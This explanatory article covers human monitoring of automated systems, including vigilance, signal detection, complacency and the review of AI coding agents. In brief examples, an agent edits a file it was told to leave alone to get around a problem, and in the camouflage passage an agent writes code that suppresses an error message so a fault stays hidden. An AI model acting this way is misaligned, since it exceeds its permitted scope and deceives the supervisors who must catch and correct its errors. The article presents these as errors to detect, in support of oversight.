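# How Humans Detect and Recover from Errors When Supervising Automated Systems

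## What supervising an automated system involves

Supervising an automated system means watching it carry out a task and correcting, stopping or replacing it when it goes wrong. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, operators supervise automated systems in the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants, and drivers supervise cars that steer themselves. Software developers have recently begun to supervise AI systems that write and run code. An automation error is any action, output or omission by the system that departs from what the task required.

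Supervising an automated system is difficult mostly because the system is usually right. A supervisor may have nothing to correct for hours or weeks, then have a few seconds to notice a fault, or need to spot it in one line of a long list of changes. Most of what psychologists and engineers know about the problem comes from aviation, air traffic control, process plants and driving. Research on supervising newer AI systems dates mostly from 2025 and 2026.

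### Supervisory control

Engineers call the arrangement supervisory control, by analogy with managing staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, explains the analogy. A manager gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions, then summarize what happened for the manager. The relation between a person and a computer is much the same. In the strict sense of the term, the computer must also close a control loop, meaning it senses the state of a process, acts on it and senses again on its own. The simplest case in the report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and pushes the "door open" button while the doors are closing automatically.

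Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments form a fast loop, intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning feeds into planning at the longest intervals. Sheridan's *Automation* lists six functions, with diagnosing as a separate one between monitoring and intervening. The separation is useful because a supervisor can know that something is wrong without knowing what.

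A pilot's work with an autopilot closely follows the cycle. The pilot works out the route, enters an altitude and a heading, and selects a mode. The autopilot then moves the control surfaces while the pilot compares the instruments with the plan, ready to change a setting or disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

A developer using a coding agent fits this description less neatly. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on files, programs or services. A coding agent receives a request in ordinary language, explores the existing code, decides on an approach, edits files and runs commands. AI agents have spread quickly among developers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller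 follow-up in April 2026. Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, studied how far the old cycle still applies. They watched 19 experienced developers at work and had them diagram their own supervision. The resulting model has seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. Plan includes the first round of instruction, since the agent can act directly on a plan in plain language. Wait is when the developer leaves the agent running and does something else (one participant mentioned YouTube). In Review, the developer inspects the finished work, then either prompts the agent to correct it or corrects it by hand. In Update Assets, which is optional, the developer writes lessons into files that guide the agent next time.

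Pilots have no real equivalent of Review, because nobody can send back a finished flight for changes. Developers can often catch an error in an agent's code before it does harm, but this is only partly true of the agent's other actions. As Wu and colleagues point out, an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the code. Many agents therefore stop before such actions and show an approval prompt, which asks the person to allow or refuse the next action.

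### Monitoring and taking over

The classic account of why this work is hard is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants. Bainbridge, a psychologist, started from the designer's view that the human operator is unreliable and should be eliminated. The designer therefore automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator gets little support for any of them. Bainbridge sorted them into two jobs. The operator has to monitor whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

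Taking over requires skills that operators don't get to practice while the automation is in control. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may overshoot too, and may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last correction. This loss of skill matters more because something has usually already gone wrong with the process when the operator takes over.

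An operator who takes over from an automated system also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. They lack what is now called situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. People who have been watching a process instead of running it intervene more slowly and less effectively. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017) describe this as the out-of-the-loop phenomenon in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, and loss of situation awareness is one part of it.

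Bainbridge considered monitoring impossible in one respect. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and if the designers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable that judgment is. Supervisors also become less attentive over time to a display on which little happens, an effect called the vigilance decrement. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

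This argument applies somewhat less strongly to AI agents. Bainbridge considered decisions that designers could specify completely, in a process that keeps running while the operator checks them. A developer can stop the agent, read the code slowly and run it on examples. But the developer's request is rarely a complete specification, so there may be no fixed rule to check the agent against.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, objects that the field of human factors treats variability in human performance as a liability, even though few of the field's own solutions would work without it. Bainbridge had similarly noted that procedures cannot cover every possibility, and that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

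### The error-management cycle

*Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) reviews research on what people do when automation errs, and defines error management as detecting, understanding and correcting errors. Anticipation is a useful step to add before these. An Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) study, based on interviews with 14 highly experienced airline instructors and check captains, treats avoiding errors as the first stage of managing them. The study dealt with pilots' own errors, but expecting trouble at a certain point gives a supervisor the same advantage with a machine's errors.

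In the full cycle, a pilot supervising an autopilot might know that the aircraft should level off at 10,000 feet and decide to watch the altimeter as the aircraft gets close (anticipating). The pilot then sees the aircraft climb through 10,000 feet (detecting), finds that the autopilot is in a mode that ignores the selected altitude (understanding), and selects another mode or pushes the nose down by hand (correcting). The developer might expect an agent to make changes outside its task and list the files it must leave alone. The developer might then find one of those files among the changes, work out that the agent altered it to get around a problem elsewhere, and restore the old version.

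Supervisors can sometimes correct an error before they understand it. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot and investigate later, and a developer can discard an afternoon of an agent's work without knowing what went wrong. This limits the damage but leaves the cause in place, so the error may return on the next attempt.

People who work together can often tell from signs of fatigue, such as slowed speech or a missed radio call, that a colleague is about to make more errors. An AI agent makes errors without showing signs of fatigue, so its supervisor has to anticipate them from other information, such as the kind of task or the agent's record on similar tasks.

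McBride and colleagues sort the influences on error management into four groups of variables:

- *Automation variables* belong to the machine, for instance how often it fails and how much it displays about its own state.
- *Person variables* belong to the supervisor. Training and knowledge of the system are obvious ones.
- *Task variables* include what an error would cost and how much effort a check takes.
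- *Emergent variables* arise when a particular person uses a particular machine for a particular task. Workload and situation awareness are examples, and so is trust.

Trust is an example of why the last group needs to be separate. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators behave according to how trustworthy they perceive a system to be, regardless of how trustworthy it actually is. One pilot can therefore monitor an autopilot closely while another hardly monitors the same autopilot at all. The practical purpose of the scheme is to identify the variables that designers and trainers can change.

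### Kinds of error

To call something an error, somebody has to judge what the correct course was. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) make this point in *State of science*, and trace the word "error" to a Latin term for wandering or going astray. The judgment is mostly simple for an autopilot, because the assigned altitude is a number, but it can be hard for a coding agent. One developer in the study by Park and colleagues said that a plan cannot capture everything the developer intends, that the agent fills some gaps by guessing, and that the guesses become visible only at review. Part of that developer's job is to work out the correct course while checking whether the agent followed it.

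Researchers on human error distinguish slips, lapses and mistakes. A slip is a faulty execution of a sound intention. Read and colleagues recount a wartime example from the Boeing B-17 bomber, which had identical switches for the flaps and landing gear, side by side. Pilots who meant to retract the flaps on landing retracted the wheels instead. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis solved the problem by fixing a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other. A lapse is a failure to carry out a required step, such as forgetting a checklist item. In a mistake, the intention itself is wrong, so the person carries out the wrong plan, perhaps flawlessly.

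These categories describe human minds, but they can also be used to sort machine errors by their outward form. An agent that edits the wrong one of two similarly named files has made something like a slip, and one that leaves out a requested test has made something like a lapse. An agent that misreads the request and builds the wrong feature well has done something that resembles a mistake. This form is probably the hardest to spot from the details, since every detail agrees with the wrong plan. Supervisors also make all three kinds of error. For example, a pilot who dials in the wrong altitude will see the autopilot fly to it perfectly.

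Whether an error is signalled matters even more to the supervisor. A signalled error comes with an alarm, a failed test or some other outside sign, while the supervisor has to find a silent error by looking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) built their experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* on this contrast: some faults in an agent's code made the automatic checks fail, and others passed them. Whether an error is silent depends on the checks around it as much as on the error itself, so adding a test can turn a silent error into a signalled one.

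Automation can also hide a fault that would otherwise show, which Bainbridge called "camouflage". If an engine slowly loses thrust, the autopilot keeps the aircraft on its heading by moving the controls a little further each minute, so the heading looks steady until the controls reach their limit. An agent can similarly hide a software fault by writing code that suppresses an error message, so the program appears to run normally. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

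### Measuring detection

The standard measure of how well people find errors comes from signal detection theory. Each inspection has four possible outcomes, because the work either contains an error or doesn't, and the supervisor either reports one or doesn't. The numbers below are for an invented supervisor who inspects 250 pieces of work, 50 of which contain an error.

| | Work contains an error | Work is correct |
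|---|---|---|
| Supervisor calls it an error | Hit (40) | False alarm (20) |
| Supervisor lets it pass | Miss (10) | Correct rejection (180) |

The hit rate H is the share of faulty work that the supervisor catches, here 40/50 = 0.80. The false-alarm rate F is the share of correct work that the supervisor calls faulty, here 20/200 = 0.10. Neither rate means much alone, since a supervisor who calls everything faulty has a perfect H.

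The theory assumes that every case gives the observer some amount of evidence of error. The amounts vary from case to case and form one bell curve for correct work and another, further along the scale but equally wide, for faulty work. The observer raises an alarm whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Two quantities then describe the observer:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, and it measures how well the observer tells errors from correct behavior. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centers, and it measures how much evidence the observer wants before calling something an error. When c is 0, the observer leans neither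 way, and when it is positive, the observer tends to let things pass. For the supervisor in the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22.

A colleague who inspects the same work catches only 26 of the 50 errors and raises 4 false alarms. The hit rate of 0.52 and false-alarm rate of 0.02 give a d′ of 2.10 and a c of 1.00. The two supervisors separate good work from bad about equally well, but the colleague needs more evidence before reporting an error and so looks far worse when judged by hits alone. Clearer displays or more revealing tests can raise d′, while c may shift if false alarms have milder consequences or the supervisor learns how much harm a miss causes.

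Neither formula includes the prevalence, which is the share of inspected cases that contain an error. Prevalence in the table is 20%, and 40 of the first supervisor's 60 alarms are right. Suppose the machine improves until only 1% of its work is faulty, and the supervisor keeps the same H and F. In 1,000 pieces of work, the supervisor then catches 8 of the 10 errors and raises 99 false alarms. Only about 7% of the alarms are right, even though d′ and c have not changed.

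Rare errors also complicate the calculation. A supervisor who catches all three errors in a session has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the counts slightly to get a usable figure. The formulas also don't distinguish supervisors who looked and missed an error from those who never looked. A pilot who was reading a chart while the altitude drifted had no evidence to weigh, but the error still counts as a miss. A low d′ may therefore reflect where the pilot was looking more than any inability to recognize the error.

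## Why attention to rare errors declines

People watching for rare signals catch fewer of them as the watch goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. They also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer, even at the start of a watch. Both effects matter to a supervisor whose system seldom fails. Their causes partly differ, but the most famous experiment on the subject doesn't separate the two effects.

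### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe the test he designed to imitate the radar's sweep. A thin hand like a clock's moved in regular steps over a white background and occasionally made a double jump. The observer's only task for two hours was to watch the hand and press a button at each double jump. The hand made about 12 double jumps per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*. At one step a second, fewer than 1 step in 100 was a double jump.

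In Mackworth's 1948 results, observers caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 74% in the second, so the average observer went from missing two to missing three. Detection fell only about another two percentage points over the final hour. Later studies mostly find the same steep early fall followed by a shallower one in group averages, but Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individual observers rarely follow this curve. A supervisor therefore can't count on staying alert for exactly 30 minutes.

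Any explanation of the decline should also account for some of Mackworth's other results. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling observers how they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Because a telephone call could restore performance, eye fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

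### Rival explanations

Resource depletion theory holds that close watching uses up an observer's limited mental resources faster than they can recover, so detection declines. The best support comes from experiments in which the decline grew steeper when researchers made the task more demanding. Sleep deprivation also makes it steeper. But Warm and colleagues found a contrary result in 1984, when they had observers watch pairs of digits. When a signal was any pair differing by no more than one, detections fell over time as usual. When the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, which is harder to judge, detections rose. Later experiments failed to reproduce the rise, so it is only weak evidence against the theory. Some researchers have also found that low blood sugar has no effect on sustained attention, which counts against a literal version of the theory in which the brain runs short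 of fuel.

Underload theories hold that a monotonous task gives the mind too little to do, so people get bored and their attention drifts to unrelated thoughts. In one experiment, people did worse on an undemanding monitoring task than on one combined with a second task. In others, people reported more off-task thoughts as the session went on, and *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) directly links such thoughts to the decline in performance. The evidence for depletion theories counts against underload theories, which predict that a harder task should hold attention better. Both may be partly right. In one experiment, performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load, although a later attempt did not find the same pattern.

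According to the opportunity-cost account, observers remain able to keep watching but have less and less reason to. People unconsciously weigh the value of continuing against the value of whatever else they could be doing, and when the display is empty, the alternatives usually seem more valuable. This fits the finding that rewards improve performance during a watch. It fits less well with how briefly the improvement lasts, since a reward that is still on offer should still be worth working for. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019) notes that the performance of Mackworth's observers also declined despite instruction and motivation to succeed.

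In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined several of these ideas into resource control theory. Under this theory, mental capacity stays constant, but the mind wanders by default, and the control that keeps it on the task weakens over time. In one study, people whose detection fell more also tended to lose more control over distracting information, as the theory predicts, but the correlation was small. Another study found no decline in this kind of control during the session.

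Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in different proportions. That seems right, because the experiment that best supports one account is often the one that another explains worst. Having several causes would make the decline harder to remedy, since a supervisor suffering from depletion needs rest, while one suffering from underload needs more to do.

### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

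Observers may miss more errors over time because they become less able to distinguish errors from normal events (lower d′), become more reluctant to report them (higher c), or stop paying attention altogether for a while.

Researchers disagreed from the start about whether observers become less sensitive to rare signals or only more cautious about reporting them. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became more cautious and no less sensitive, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported in the same year that sensitivity fell. To reconcile these findings, Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, for example by judging whether a tone was slightly louder than usual. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity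 in the great majority, across many kinds of task. The average effect size was 0.71 (roughly, the drop divided by the random spread in the scores).

Some of that loss may be an artifact of how researchers calculate d′. Observers in these experiments make very few false alarms, so their false-alarm rate can barely fall when they become more cautious. Suppose an observer becomes more cautious and hits drop from 80% to 60%, while recorded false alarms stay at zero. The researcher has to replace the zero with the same small number in both calculations, so the calculated d′ drops by 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, even though only the criterion has changed.

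Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this argument in 2016 and tested it with words. Participants had to respond to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, the other words included some creatures without four legs, which led to false alarms. When the researchers compared only the targets and these lures, they found that observers became more cautious over time but lost no sensitivity. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that this kind of experiment is unsuited to separating sensitivity from bias in vigilance tasks. Klein and Feltmate add that Thomson and colleagues left out much of the older literature.

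A better method is to vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people respond at each strength, which produces an S-shaped curve. Each kind of decline changes the curve differently. Greater caution shifts it toward stronger signals, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top, because someone who isn't attending will miss even an obvious signal. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared curves from the first and last parts of a visual monitoring task performed by 99 young adults, and found all three changes.

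Since then the case for a loss of sensitivity has weakened. Klein and Feltmate report that other researchers applied the same method to a large existing data set that had seemed to show a sensitivity loss, and found evidence of lapses instead. In a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) attributed most of the decrement to caution and lapses. The largest purpose-built test is *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, in which 356 people judged the distance between pairs of small marks through visual noise, 40 times a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a sensitivity loss but found decisive evidence against one. They also reanalyzed an earlier study and traced its apparent sensitivity loss to a badly specified model. These findings count against depletion theory, which predicts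 that a drained observer will see less well.

Observers grow more cautious during a watch because they tend to begin it expecting more signals than they will get, and they respond less as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that found strong support for this explanation. Part of what looks like fading attention may therefore be people learning how rare the signals are.

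Most of these experiments use dim lights, faint tones and small distances, whereas a supervisor usually has to judge what something means. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, came closer to this. Their participants played cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four numbers representing activity on four servers, and they pressed a key if the numbers as a group looked too high. Malicious activity averaged 510 and normal activity 490, with plenty of overlap, and a fifth of the displays were malicious. The researchers modeled the chance of a key press as

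P(yes) = (1 − φ) × Φ((R − κ)/τ) + φ × π

Here φ is the lapse rate, the share of displays the person isn't attending to, and π is the chance of pressing the key anyway during a lapse. When the person is attending, the response depends on how far R, the average of the four numbers, is above a cut-off, κ. The person estimates that average with a random error of typical size τ, and the function Φ turns the distance into a probability.

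Over 12 minutes, the 180 participants analyzed lapsed more often (φ rose from 5% to 7%) and pressed the key less during lapses (π fell from 70% to 56%). But their estimates became more accurate (τ fell from 8.7 to 8.0), and the cut-off didn't move. The actual hit rate dropped by about one percentage point, too little to count as a clear decline. This suggests that practice at a judgment can offset some of the decline in attention. It doesn't show that people can watch a real network all day, because 12 minutes is short and 20% is a high rate of attacks.

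### From the laboratory to real jobs

The psychologist Peter Hancock calls the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. He argues that the decrement comes from forcing people to keep watch, and that laboratories produce it by imposing dull tasks nobody would choose. Hemmerich and colleagues agree that experiments need to be more realistic but reject the claim that the decrement is iatrogenic. They cite studies in which drivers of automated cars got worse at detecting critical events over time in realistic conditions, and others that found similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. Jumping spiders show a comparable decline in the laboratory, and caffeine reduces it, so resentment of a tedious experiment is unlikely to be the whole cause.

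The best-known exception is mammography. Researchers found no decline in sensitivity over time among people inspecting mammograms for cancer. Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that high stakes may be the reason, since missing a signal in a laboratory has virtually no consequences. But the newer experiments suggest that sensitivity is the part of performance least likely to decline, so a reader with steady sensitivity could still grow more cautious about reporting cancer and miss more cases by the end of a session.

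Researchers need many false alarms to calculate d′ reliably, so they add confusing lures or ask for a confidence rating after every event. Both methods make the task less like a real watch, where little happens and people rarely respond.

Another difference is control over pace, which probably helps some supervisors more than others. Experiments show that people monitor better when they can set the speed of events. A developer can read an agent's changes slowly, but someone supervising a self-steering car on a motorway can't slow the events they are monitoring, so their task is much more like Mackworth's.

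### How rarity causes misses

Low prevalence causes misses for reasons that have little to do with how long people have been watching. Baddeley and Colquhoun showed this in 1969 using displays of six disks in a row, where the signal was one slightly larger disk. They varied how often a signal appeared, from 2% to 36% of displays. As Klein and Feltmate recount, people reported fewer signals and made fewer false alarms when signals were rarer. Sensitivity did not change over the session.

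Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner made the effect widely known in 2005 with a rough imitation of airport baggage screening, in which volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare. In later work with more realistic X-ray images of bags, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly changed the criterion, with little loss of sensitivity.

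A stricter criterion can be a reasonable response to rare errors, and signal detection theory gives a formula for how strict it should be. Let p be the prevalence. For any piece of evidence, the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the work contained an error than if it were correct. The odds that there really is an error equal this ratio times p/(1 − p). Raising an alarm is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The ideal observer therefore raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio is greater than

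β* = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)

For two bell curves of equal width, the corresponding criterion is c = ln(β*)/d′. The table shows the results for an observer with a d′ of 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | β* | c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 99 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 100 times a false alarm | 0.99 | About 0 | 84% | 16% |

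When 1% of the work is faulty and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal observer misses nine errors out of ten. In 10,000 pieces of work, 100 of them faulty, this observer would miss 90 errors and raise about 5 false alarms, making about 95 wrong decisions. Someone who approved everything without looking would make 100. Under these conditions, careful inspection at this level of sensitivity is barely better than not looking, so lapses of attention do little harm.

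In real supervision, a miss is often far more harmful than a false alarm. If it is 100 times as harmful, the ideal criterion returns almost to neutral, and the observer catches 84 of the 100 errors but also raises roughly 1,580 false alarms, about 19 for every real error found. A supervisor has to keep investigating suspicions even though 95% of them turn out to be nothing. After a few hundred false alarms, the supervisor would naturally become stricter, but going back to the strict criterion from the middle row would nearly triple the total harm.

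People seem to adjust less than the formula implies they should. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, an ideal observer who missed 7% of targets with a neutral criterion would miss about 53% at 1% prevalence. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30%. The comparison is rough because the model doesn't account for volunteers ending their searches early. Giving people better evidence also helps more than urging them to try harder. Raising d′ from 2 to 3 lifts the ideal observer's hit rate at 1% prevalence from 10% to 49%, even if both kinds of error are equally bad.

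Supervisors of a reliable system may also check it less often and so miss errors while they aren't looking, whatever their criterion for reporting one. Rarity also complicates Mackworth's result, because observers who at first expected more double jumps than they got would have grown more cautious about reporting them as they learned how few there were.

### Too little to do and too much to check

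Most of this research concerns people with too little to do. Developers who work with AI often have too much to do, because the AI produces code quickly and someone has to check it. Some researchers call fatigue from underload "passive" and fatigue from overload "active", and both can impair monitoring.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Help Hurts*, measured the burden of checking in an experiment with 60 participants and three programming tasks in Python. They compared working without AI with three ways of using the same AI model: inline suggestions, a chat window and a structured form for requests. Keeping the model fixed meant that differences between the three came from the interface. They then built an index of verification load from signs of checking and repair that any condition would leave behind:

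- failed runs
- the time before the code first compiled
- the amount of code that participants wrote and then changed
- pauses
- switches between activities

AI assistance reduced immediate workload, sped up the work and improved its correctness. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the load of verifying the AI's output partly accounted for the rise. That load depended on the interface and the task's complexity.

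The index is an indirect measure. A long pause may mean that someone is checking the AI's code, or that they are stuck, which also happens without AI. The experiment consisted mostly of a single session on short tasks. It provides fair evidence that checking is tiring, but it doesn't establish that tired developers miss more errors. Correctness scores can't show whether they do, because the scores combine the quality of the AI's code with the developer's success in correcting it.

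*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of developers trying to understand existing code, found that AI assistance increased their workload even at the start, for both short and long programs. Developers who knew the programming language well read more efficiently than others without AI, but using it increased their workload by about as much. The proposed explanation is that developers still had to understand the code and now also had to compare the AI's account with their own.

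The two studies have conflicting results on immediate workload, probably because their tasks differ. An AI that writes code does some of the developer's work, although checking the code offsets part of the saving. When an AI explains code, the developer still has to read the code, so checking the explanation is mostly extra work.

Developers who delegate whole tasks to an agent may get both kinds of fatigue in one afternoon, because they have nothing to do while the agent runs and then hundreds of changed lines to review when it stops. More work during the wait would relieve the boredom, but more checking would make the review harder.

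## How reliability changes how often people check

Supervisors of a reliable system can also miss even obvious errors because they have stopped looking. Psychologists call this complacency, which means checking a system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant.

Complacency is easy to confuse with the vigilance decrement and automation bias. The vigilance decrement affects people who are still watching. Automation bias means relying on automation instead of checking for oneself, and so following its recommendation or missing a problem it didn't flag. A pilot who stops looking at the altimeter because the autopilot has always leveled off correctly is complacent, while one who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning shows automation bias. Complacency and automation bias overlap when a pilot relies on the warning system to report engine trouble and therefore never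 looks at the engine gauges.

### Complacency in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Across two experiments, 40 volunteers used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. They had to step in whenever the routine missed one. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some volunteers, either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for the others.

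After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, compared with about 82% for those whose automation varied in reliability. It made little difference whether the constant level was high or low, even though the less reliable automation missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Whether reliability was constant seems to have mattered more here than how high it was. But May and colleagues, also in 1993, found that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later tested 120 non-pilots on a similar task and again found more complacency when reliability was constantly high.

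When Parasuraman and colleagues gave volunteers only the gauges to watch, the volunteers caught nearly every failure, regardless of how reliable the automated routine was. This is the best evidence that complacency differs from the vigilance decrement, which typically appears when people have only one thing to watch. But the routine failed between two and seven times every ten minutes, far more often than most systems people supervise at work, so the result doesn't show that a supervisor with a single task is safe.

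Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies that came closer to working conditions. Volunteers flew a simulator by hand while monitoring automated systems that seldom failed. Those who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less effectively. Bailey (2004), in the dissertation *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, concluded that complex tasks and long experience may severely impair people's ability to spot unexpected states in a highly reliable system. The estimates are bound to be rough because a system that almost never fails gives each volunteer few failures to catch.

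### Omission and commission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) studied an aid that also recommended what to do. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 students flew a basic simulator, half with the aid and half with the instruments alone. Those with the aid knew that it was very reliable but imperfect, and they could check all of its output against instruments that were always right.

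On six occasions the aid didn't report an event that needed a response. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, while students without it responded correctly to 97%. Missing an event because the automation didn't flag it is called an error of omission. On six other occasions the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, which is called an error of commission.

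Commission and omission errors probably need different remedies. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews did no better than individuals, and that training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. This is probably because a recommendation can prompt a trained person to verify it, but when the automation misses something, the person has to look without being prompted.

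### Why experts are affected too

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, traced complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks shifts attention from the automated one to the manual ones, where neglect has immediate consequences. If nothing goes wrong, the decision seems sound, so trust grows and the person checks even less. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice doesn't help much because people working with a reliable system mostly learn to leave it alone.

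Some people look at the reading that contradicts the automation and still don't register it, so a supervisor's eye movements can show that they checked the reading but not that they noticed the contradiction.

In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although the other indications were normal. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers fell from about 82% to about 46%. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites the inexperienced readers' result as evidence that checking with an AI's suggestion in view degrades judgment. Some of the gap must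 come from correct suggestions helping people, however, so it overstates the damage compared with reading unaided.

### When not checking is the right choice

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the main objection to this research, which is that missed failures don't prove complacency. An operator with many gauges should look most often at those that change or fail most often, and only occasionally at one that hardly ever fails. Even an operator who does this perfectly will miss some failures that happen while they are looking elsewhere. To prove complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often.

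Many studies don't set a standard of correct checking. Singh and colleagues, for example, define complacency as an inability to detect an automation malfunction, so every miss counts as complacency. The 1993 experiment had no such standard either, so its volunteers may have divided their attention sensibly between the gauges and the flying. That explanation is less convincing for the group that missed about seven malfunctions every ten minutes. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly criticize the term "over-reliance" because it can misidentify the cause of an error and so lead to remedies that don't work.

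In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had volunteers run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. As a standard for complete checking, they worked out which readings a person needed to see to confirm each diagnosis. The volunteers generally looked at fewer, but a complete check may not be worth the effort.

To find out whether a check is worthwhile, let p be the probability that a piece of work contains an error, q the chance that a check finds it, L the loss if it gets through, and k the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, the supervisor pays k and still loses p(1 − q)L on average from errors that the check misses. Checking is cheaper when

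k + p(1 − q)L < pL, which simplifies to p·q·L > k

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to review a coding agent's change to a billing system. An error would cost $10,000, a review has a 60% chance of finding it, and the developer's time costs $30. The review is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 30/(0.6 × 10,000), or 0.5%. If 2% of such changes are faulty, a $30 review saves $120 on average. If only 0.1% are faulty, it saves $6 on average, so a developer who skips it is not being complacent.

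The calculation assumes that finding an error prevents the whole loss and that false alarms cost nothing. If a tenth of correct changes set off false alarms that each cost $50 to investigate, the threshold rises slightly, to about 0.58%.

The bigger difficulty is estimating p, because a supervisor who rarely checks learns little about silent errors and may underestimate it. In the billing example, the developer would need about 1,000 consecutive reviews without finding an error to be 95% confident that p was below 0.5%. Moray and Inagaki were right that rare checking can be optimal, but few supervisors have the records to show that it is optimal in their own case.

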